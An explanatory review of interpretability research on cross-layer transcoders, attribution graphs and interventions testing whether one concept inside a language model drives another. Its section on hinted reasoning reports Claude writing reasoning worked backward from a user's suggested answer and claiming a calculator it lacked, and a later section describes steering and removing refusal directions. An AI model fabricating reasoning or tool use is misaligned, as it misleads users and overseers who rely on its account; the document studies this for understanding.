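ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. For example, if $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$ and $f=0$. The sum $e+f+g+h$ is 2 if both pairs differ and 1 if only one does, so $i$ is 1 only when the whole expression is true. The true chain therefore runs from the inputs (A) to the comparisons (B) to the answer (C).

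Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the comparisons and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the pairs matched. A graph built from this CLT has correct arrows from A to B, but it also has false arrows from A straight to C and none from B to C.

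Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data recovered the chain. Their second-layer features took input only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and were active only when the expression was true.

An intervention shows that the CLT graph is wrong. If we stop the second layer from reading $e$ through $h$, the network's answer is always 0. In the CLT graph, the answer doesn't depend on those values, so the intervention should change nothing.

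A single layer can replace two here because there are so few cases to recognise. The feature

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four features of this kind, one for each true combination, add up exactly to $i$.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Neither accuracy nor sparsity, the two goals of a CLT's training, requires it to keep the model's intermediate steps. Once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer costs little. In a CLT that simply limits the number of active features, it costs nothing. The version that Ameisen and colleagues trained also penalises what features write:

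$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The vector $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins a feature's output vectors for all layers end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt N$. Without the tanh, a feature with activation 1 that writes to two layers would incur a penalty of 1.41, while two such features that each write to one layer would incur a total penalty of 2. The tanh widens this gap because it flattens out as its input grows, so for very active features the penalties approach 1 and 2.

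The shortcut is useful only if it doesn't need too many extra features. A shallow network often needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, so many shortcuts in a language model could need too many features to be useful. The argument therefore shows that training has a bias towards skipping steps, but not how often training produces a shortcut.

In the invented example, C equals 0.9A on a prompt where only "Dallas" activates "Texas", so a CLT can reproduce C with a shortcut, a single arrow of weight 0.9 from A to C.

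| Feature ablated | Change in C in the model | Change in C implied by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A ("Dallas") | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| B ("Texas") | −0.4 | 0 |

Ablating "Dallas" gives the expected result and seems to confirm the graph. Only ablating "Texas" reveals the mistake. A mention of Houston also activates "Texas", but the CLT can account for that with another shortcut, from "Houston" to "say Austin". Its reconstruction can remain accurate as long as it has a shortcut for each common route into "Texas".

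In such a graph, "Texas" appears not to influence the answer. It may not even have a node to ablate, as in the Boolean network, where no CLT feature read the comparisons. A researcher would then have to find "Texas" another way, such as with a per-layer transcoder or a probe.

A collapsed chain may be correct, because several layers can build up the same feature together. To check whether the graph has instead skipped a step, Lange and colleagues propose cutting the connection between the layers involved. The behaviour should survive if the layers are only adding to the same feature, but fail if a later layer needs the earlier result to compute something new. The mutual reinforcement of Copenhagen and Denmark features, which disappeared in the CLT graph, would be a good case for this test.

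### Signs of shortcuts in language models

A real language model's weights are learned, not set by hand, so there is no known chain to compare with. Lange and colleagues instead looked for side effects of the bias. If early features in a CLT replace computation from later layers, more features should be active in the early layers. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at a time. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the number of active features was similar across layers.

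Other CLTs distribute their active features differently across layers. In the multi-group replication report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, the number of active features generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. In Qwen3-8B, *Cross-Layer TopK* let a CLT divide 360 active features freely among 36 layers. The number of active features per layer peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the part of the model that was hardest to reconstruct.

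Some of the Qwen results still fit the argument. Layer 3 got 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer got only 0.9. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to early features writing to later layers with little downside. This pattern could reflect efficient sharing or skipped computation, and the study did not include interventions that would distinguish the two.

Lange and colleagues also compared two sets of attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, one made with an existing CLT and the other with Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. They report 60 prompts in the text but 45 in a figure caption. The prompts included memorised passages, sentences written for the test and sentences from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive arrows by the layer of the source feature. The total rose steadily with depth in the per-layer graphs, but nearly all of it came from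 layers 0 and 1 in the CLT graphs.

The difference is striking, but even a faithful CLT would shift some weight to early layers. If a feature persists from layer 0 to layer 10, a CLT can represent it once, at layer 0, and credit all its later effects to that layer. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such a feature can look the same as a shortcut.

A known mechanism in GPT-2 small allows a more direct comparison. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the second year with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traced the same task with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and found many relevant features, but some behaved less like a greater-than comparison than the neurons did. One of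 the most influential features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a start of 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11.

A lookup table would produce narrow features like the second one. But Goodfire selected all its features using the single prompt about 1711, and notes that combining several prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit. It also measured each feature's output in isolation, which ignores how features combine.

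### Two accounts of the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the MIT licence, a common software licence that gives permission to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. The two kinds of transcoder led to opposite explanations.

The per-layer graph had two groups of late features at the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. On this account, the prediction comes largely from general grammar, with a correction from memorised knowledge of the licence.

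The CLT graph also had a feature that promotes "sell" and one that was active at exactly the commas in this list. Both got most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identified single tokens or were active on almost everything. The graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features. If this graph is right, the model recognises the licence and looks up the next word.

To test whether the verb-list features were real, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and none of those without. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling". They were also active on an invented licence, where steering them made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely.

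These experiments show that the features can control the form of the verb in text the model can't have memorised, so the CLT omitted something that can matter. They don't show how much the features contribute to "sell" in the actual licence, because multiplying a feature by a negative factor reverses it instead of removing it. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this prompt, and that the PLTs could have invented the intermediate structure. They also point out that their Boolean network had only 16 inputs and that they didn't study attention. In the abstract, they call the evidence from language models preliminary.

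### Does a skipped step matter?

In an online discussion of the work, one commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the Boolean network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Such inputs may be harder to find than the comment assumes. The lookup table of four ReLU features described above gives the same answer as the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. They can differ outside that range. For example, with $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=0$, the network gives 1 and the table gives 0. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained has different weights, so it might differ from the network at smaller inputs.

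Lange liked the proposed test but replied that faithfulness requires more than good predictions on new inputs. For example, two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Another commenter argued that a single layer could compute the Boolean function, so a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that used only one layer might count as faithful. Lange rejected this because the network being explained uses two steps.

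Lange's stricter standard seems right for determining direction. If B influences C, then changing B changes C, and a graph that omits the arrow from B to C gets the result of that experiment wrong even if it predicts the output for every prompt. The omission may be harmless if the graph is only used to predict how a model will behave on new text.

Another objection was that the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the training objective encourages such omissions, and that more case studies were under way. One example shows that the two methods can disagree completely about a prompt, but not how often they do.

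### Memorised examples in a single layer

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that asks readers to treat its results as preliminary, gives an example with only one layer. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these ReLU features. Olah then mixed in many copies of one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. When about 5% of the training data consisted of $p$, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected $p$ and produced the whole output. The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$ because that takes one active feature instead of the three needed to represent it correctly. Memorisation increased with repetition and with the strength of the penalty.

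Such a feature creates influences that the layer doesn't have. Suppose it writes $p$ multiplied by $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and no other feature is active. On $p$, it matches the layer's output, (1, 1, 1). If we lower $x_1$ to 0.5, the layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph would show $x_1$ influencing all three outputs, although in the layer it affects only the first.

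The text of the MIT licence appears very often on the internet, so it could serve as $p$ when researchers train transcoders on web text. A "memorised licence" feature in a graph might then reflect what the transcoder memorised, even if the language model relies on grammar. Both kinds of transcoder can have this problem, so agreement between them wouldn't rule it out.

### Matching how outputs respond to inputs

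Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. The absolute-value layer has a diagonal Jacobian, since each output depends only on its own input. The memorised feature adds entries off the diagonal. Jacobian matching penalises the difference between the transcoder's matrix and the real layer's:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{T}}\|_F^2=\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v-J_{\mathrm{T}}v\|_2^2$$

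The left side sums the squared differences between all the entries, which would take a lot of compute for a large layer. The right side equals the left side when the entries of $v$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each sample takes little compute.

In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three inputs were slightly distorted. A transcoder might learn to match the Jacobian artificially by using barely active features with large weights, which affect the Jacobian a lot and the sparsity penalty very little. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian will contain small effects from those other features, which a good explanation should leave out.

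*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, measured how well existing transcoders match the Jacobian. It divides their features into neuron features and the rest. A neuron feature has input and output vectors that both closely match those of a single MLP neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features account for 58% to 83% of all feature activity, depending on model size.

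In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched the MLP just as well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The other features were also less reproducible. Two transcoders with 32,000 features, trained from different random starting points, shared about 9,800 features, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features.

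If most of the remaining features don't reproduce how the MLP responds to small changes, their arrows are doubtful evidence of influence. But even a good transcoder should score below 1 because of the small effects Olah describes, and nobody knows how far below. The study also tested only small changes around ordinary activity, not ablations or other large edits. Some of the other features represent concepts that single neurons don't. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was active on the phrase in its strongest example 76% of the time, compared with almost never for the best-matching neuron.

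A preliminary analysis applied the same idea to CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share of its output, measured by squared length, that goes to later layers. Features with a larger share resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. The researchers suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original model. The result is consistent with the CLTs skipping steps, but we would also expect it if several layers build up a feature together, because no single neuron would then match that feature.

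### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to penalise the length of each output vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers scales with about $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$. They hadn't tried it when they published. In the online discussion, another researcher reported an informal test on Qwen 3 models, in which the change made little difference to how active features were spread across layers and made training harder to tune. One possible reason is that the tanh still gives features that write a lot a proportionally smaller penalty. The test didn't measure whether the CLTs skipped fewer steps.

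Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, limiting features to five layers would cut the number of output matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. A CLT could still skip steps within the five layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons, or penalising uneven numbers of active features across layers, though this penalty might force a layer that does little to have meaningless features.

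Researchers have tested several other designs, but mostly with measures that can't detect a skipped step. The multi-group replication report describes adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders, which could in principle capture some of the benefit of a CLT. This improved reconstruction on GPT-2 but generally lowered the replacement score. Even a higher score wouldn't have shown that the features followed the model's steps, because the score also counts influence through a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

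*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that when a transcoder with about 256,000 features began training with its input vectors close to those of real neurons, 92% of them still resembled a neuron afterward, compared with 11% after a random start. Training from the neurons also reached the same accuracy sooner. Starting this way ties features to parts of the model that a researcher can ablate directly, but the study used it only on single-layer transcoders, which can't skip from one layer to another.

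## Cases where the direction between two ideas was tested

Researchers have used interventions to test several well-known claims that one idea inside a model drives another, and later studies have retested some of those claims in other models.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", its "Texas" features may help produce the answer or may only be active at the same time. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

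"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studied how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers grouped and labelled the features before running any interventions. Then they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. After they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

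Constrained patching can guarantee the fall in "Texas", so Lindsey and colleagues regard the changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

Their swap experiment tests the role of "Texas" more directly. They found "California" features by asking the same question about Oakland. They then inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had only accompanied a memorised answer, the model should still have said "Austin". Other swaps also changed the answer, although some swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger injection.

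The swap shows the "Texas" route can decide the answer, but not how much of the answer normally comes through it. In the invented example, "say Austin" gets 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 0.4 through "Texas". Suppose a "California" feature feeds "say Sacramento" with a weight of 0.5, the same as the weight from "Texas" to "say Austin".

| Edit | "Say Austin" | "Say Sacramento" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
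| None | 0.9 | 0 | Austin |
| "Texas" set to 0, "California" to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Austin |
| "Texas" set to −0.8, "California" to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Sacramento |

More than half of the normal input to "say Austin" takes a direct route that bypasses "Texas". Because of this route, replacing "Texas" with another feature at equal strength leaves "Austin" ahead. Setting "Texas" to a negative multiple of its normal activation does change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also used negative multiples, so their result is compatible with a strong shortcut.

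There is less evidence from other models. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that circuits for this kind of recall in Gemma-2-2B, a far smaller model, look similar to Claude's. Earlier research, reviewed by Lindsey and colleagues, found two-step recall on some prompts but not on others. It also traced some wrong answers to a second step that came too late, in layers that lacked the mechanism to complete it. The Dallas result therefore may not hold for every question of the same form.

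### Planning a rhyme

A model writes a line of verse one token at a time, and it could reach a rhyme in two ways. It may improvise, so that the words already written narrow down the choice of the last one. Or it may plan, so that a feature for the rhyming word becomes active before the line begins and influences the words that lead up to it. Planning is compatible with writing one token at a time because the feature can be active before the model writes the word.

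Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using an attribution graph, they traced "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". This happened before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

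When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The wording changed well before the rhyme, as we would expect if the planned word shapes the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features influenced the wording by promoting features for comparisons. In another test, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

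Lindsey and colleagues also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This shows that such features can control a line, but not how often they normally do. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some features.

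### Planning by model size

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if a feature for the planned word meets two conditions. The feature must be present early and cause the model to produce that word later, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to produce earlier words that suit the planned one, which they call backward planning. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature at the word "Texas" might cause the later "Austin", but this would count as backward planning only if the feature also helped produce "is".

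In their simplest test, the model had to choose between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". If the model is planning ahead, an "accountant" feature should be active at "is" and promote "an". They tested this in five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

| Model size (parameters) | Prompts where "an" is correct | Features for the planned word on those prompts |
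|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always chose "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Partly successful, and better with size | Far fewer active on failures than on successes |
| 14 billion | Over 80% correct | Many active on successes and failures |

Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had chosen it correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to choose it, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a". The models are more likely to produce "a" by default, so they may not need to plan for it.

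An "accountant" feature might also promote "an" simply because the two directions overlap. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features and repeating the edits. The effects were much weaker, so much of the influence seems to pass through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

A similar test used "is" and "are". Small models calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could compute the number without using it to choose the verb before it. In a test of the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect, and the models had few features for the planned noun.

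Tests on rhyming couplets gave a mixed result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the features for that line's rhyme and amplified those for a different rhyme. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a substantial effect, because even the largest model rhymed perfectly only about 60% of the time without steering. The rhyme features therefore pass the test for forward planning.

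Backward planning also requires the words before the rhyme to prepare for it. In the larger models, steering changed those words more than random sampling did. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of each line and had the model fill it in again with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the steered ones, so the changed words didn't seem to make the new rhyme easier to reach.

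Some of the larger models' features may support planning over shorter distances. For instance, a "say night" feature sometimes became active before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the largest model's outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and led up to the word naturally.

### Other tests of rhyme planning

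Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that promoted a later word and that, when suppressed, removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. They found none. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined with features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The same prompt can therefore lead one model to plan and another to improvise.

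The same small model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one program that sorted a list, a feature promoted the digit "1" eight tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing this feature made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma, and the "1" never appeared. But to call this planning, Nainani and colleagues require only that the words in between change, not that they lead up to the later word. The steered couplets in Qwen-3 show that the first can happen without the second.

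Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found more planning in *What's the plan?*, a broader study of 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by subtracting the average activation for one rhyme from the average for another and adding 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Steering at the line's last word changed the rhyme in every model.

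Steering the model towards a different rhyme also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words led to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had the models complete what remained. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed unsteered lines with the original one.

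This seems to contradict the couplet results in Qwen-3, but the tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had to rely on the words of the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer towards the new rhyme. That signal may have been strong enough that the wording of the second line made little difference. The intermediate words could therefore suit the rhyme even if the model doesn't need them to produce it.

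Maar and colleagues also steered models' answers to questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the article changed in the expected direction in all 23 models. They conclude that planning is universal and begins at about 1 billion parameters. This seems too strong, because the steering vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions, which might include a signal for the article itself. Steering can also supply a signal that a model normally lacks, so the result is compatible with small Qwen-3 models failing to choose "an" on their own.

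In Claude, the newline was the important position. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether this holds for open models. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. The percentages below are the share of second lines that took on the other rhyme when they did this at every layer.

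| Model | Replaced at the first line's rhyme word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In most of these models, the information at the newline did not influence the rhyme. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, where control of the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30. Path patching traced this move to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90% of the strongest effect that Ma and Rui got by replacing the newline's activations at a single layer. Maar and colleagues likewise found pronounced effects at the newline only in this model and Gemma 2 9B.

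The result weakens the idea that other large models store a plan where Claude does. Those models could still plan by keeping the rhyme at the end of the first line and looking it up from there. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, over five pairs of prompts, so their experiment doesn't test whether the rhyme shapes the words leading up to it.

### Reasoning toward a hinted answer

Models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, which suggests that each step leads to the next. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a problem in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply cos(23423) by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4.

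$$\text{written reasoning: } \cos(23423) \rightarrow 0.8 \rightarrow 5\times0.8=4, \qquad \text{graph: } 4 \rightarrow 4/5 \rightarrow 0.8$$

The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. A correct but rough calculation could have given the same result, so the answer 0.8 doesn't show which account is right.

The graph supports the backward account. The main inputs to the intermediate result were the "4" in the user's hint and features for the upcoming multiplication by 5. These fed features for dividing by 5, which promoted "8". The influence runs opposite to the written argument but still follows token order, because the hint came before the written calculation.

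Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group of features in this chain, and the later groups became less active. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. They also changed the hint, a test that doesn't depend on any choice of features. Whatever answer the user suggested, Claude produced reasoning that led to it. For example, a hint of 3 requires an intermediate value of 0.6, although the cosine hasn't changed.

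In the same experiment on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and ended with the correct answer, although it sometimes wavered when the hint was wrong. A hint therefore doesn't always determine this model's reasoning. On a version of the cosine problem without a hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the transcoder could have missed one.

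In a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which Maar and colleagues cite, models biased towards a wrong answer frequently wrote explanations that justified it. This is broader evidence that a suggested answer can shape written reasoning, but it concerns behaviour. The route from the hint through division by 5 comes from one constructed example in one model. Hanna and Ameisen didn't attempt a similar analysis because Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such tasks.

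The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, and they caution that an audit would be harder without one. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The graph for the cosine problem doesn't explain why Claude attended to the hint, because it holds attention fixed.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a language model's representation of harmfulness is distinct from the direction in its activations that controls refusal. Earlier research had found this direction, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

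One study compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting tokens after the request. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it, whereas those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model refused. This gave separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

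A low similarity between two directions doesn't show whether either influences the other, or which one does. A layer can read one direction and write another at right angles to it, so the similarity could be zero even when the influence is strong. Steering can distinguish these possibilities if we measure both the model's refusals and its judgement of harm.

| Account | Effect of raising harmfulness | Effect of raising refusal |
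|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness feeds refusal | More refusal and more judged harm | More refusal only |
| Refusal feeds harmfulness | More judged harm only | More refusal and more judged harm |
| They are the same | More refusal and more judged harm | More refusal and more judged harm |
| Neither feeds the other | More judged harm only | More refusal only |

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models judged a request harmful by adding a question about whether it could cause harm, which the models answered "Certainly" or "No". Raising harmfulness on a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and it also made the models refuse when the question was left out. Raising refusal made them refuse too, but their answer to the question generally stayed "No". We would expect this pattern if harmfulness influences refusal.

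The evidence that refusal does not influence the model's judgement of harm is weaker, because models also use the word "No" to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that raising refusal changed the answer to "No" on a harmful request, where the right answer is "Certainly". The refusal direction probably promotes the word itself, so it could keep the answer at "No" on a harmless request even if it also raised the model's judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues confirmed, in reply to a reader's question below their online summary, that they counted "No" as refusal in this test. They added that the direction may promote words of refusal more than a decision to decline.

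*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested for influence both ways between refusal and moral judgement in the open model OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the model's moral judgements, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75, so refusal doesn't seem to influence them. Moral judgement is a broader measure than judged harm, but it avoids the problem with "No".

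To test the other direction, from harmfulness to refusal, Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Exchanging a single harm direction affected refusal. Exchanging more of the model's moral content had little further effect on refusal, though it continued to change moral judgement. About three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral content, so harmfulness seems to be one of several inputs to refusal. The pattern differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal responded to broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

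*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, harmful and harmless requests differed most at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal grew through the later layers. These two directions were almost at right angles at every layer. When the researchers injected a harm signal at layer 10, its effect on refusal disappeared before the output. This weakens the general claim that strengthening the harm signal produces refusal, though one failed injection can't rule out that the model uses harm information in some other form.

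### Weakened claims and reversals

A strict reversal would mean finding that A drives B, then showing by experiment that B drives A instead. The follow-up studies of planning and refusal described above don't report one. Reversals between individual features should be rare, because the order of layers and tokens rules out one direction. When a claimed influence between two features turns out to be wrong, the influence is usually weaker than it seemed, indirect or absent.

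One planning claim weakened in this way. In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict features of a model's future output from its activations on the prompt, and took the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with stories in which the next sentence had to introduce an animal. Their probes predicted the animal fairly well in some models, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3-8B.

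They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a story that led to a different animal. If those activations had determined the choice, the animal should have switched to the one from the other story. This happened in less than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. The information could be read from the activations at that token, but they had little influence on the choice. Other tokens might still have carried a plan, although the sentences gave little sign of one, since a description like "small, curious" fits a fox and many other animals.

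A true reversal could more easily occur between concepts. The closest example is the cosine problem with a hint, where the suggested answer produced the step that was supposed to lead to it. But this result overturned the direction implied by Claude's written reasoning, not one that researchers had established by experiment.

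## When opposite accounts fit the same model

Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions about which of two concepts influences the other. A claim about concepts requires a mapping from concepts to activations, and the researchers may have chosen different mappings.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes this mapping explicit. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory compares two causal models, each a set of variables with rules that compute their values from other variables. The low-level model is the neural network, with a variable for each neuron's activation. The high-level model is a small graph of concepts, such as "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin".

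An alignment connects the two. It assigns each concept its own group of neurons, without overlaps, and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the concept, such as true or false. It ignores any neurons left over. The concept graph $H$ is an abstraction of the network $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment can translate,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

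Here $\tau$ translates activations into concept values, and $\omega(i)$ is the graph intervention that corresponds to $i$. Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding edit to the graph.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, but give one group of neurons the values it would have on a different input, called the source. They make the same swap in the concept graph and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the edit is a form of activation patching. This test also requires the graph to predict the result of each patch.

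An alignment can also use directions instead of whole neurons, as in distributed alignment search. The choice of groups can give the concept graph a loop that the network doesn't have, as in the earlier chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" and back to "Dallas".

### Two concepts that always coincide

Suppose a small network reads the name of one of ten cities and answers whether the French parliament meets there. A unit in layer 1 is 1 for Paris and 0 for the other cities. That unit sets a unit in layer 2 to the same value, and the network answers "yes" if the layer-2 unit is 1.

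In the name-first account, layer 1 represents "the city is Paris" and layer 2 represents "the city is France's capital". In the capital-first account, these labels are reversed.

| Base | Source | Unit replaced | Name-first account | Capital-first account | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Paris | Layer 1 | "Paris" makes "capital" true | "Capital" makes "Paris" true | Yes |
| Lyon | Paris | Layer 2 | Only "capital" becomes true | Only "Paris" becomes true | Yes |
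| Paris | Lyon | Layer 1 | "Paris" makes "capital" false | "Capital" makes "Paris" false | No |
| Paris | Lyon | Layer 2 | Only "capital" becomes false | Only "Paris" becomes false | No |

Ten cities give 100 pairs of base and source for each unit, and both accounts predict all 200 answers correctly. Interventions can't distinguish between these accounts, as they can between Markov equivalent graphs, because both accounts describe the units' behavior identically. Layer 1's influence on layer 2 is a fact about the network, but the direction of the arrow between the two concepts also depends on the labels, and these tests don't support one labelling over the other.

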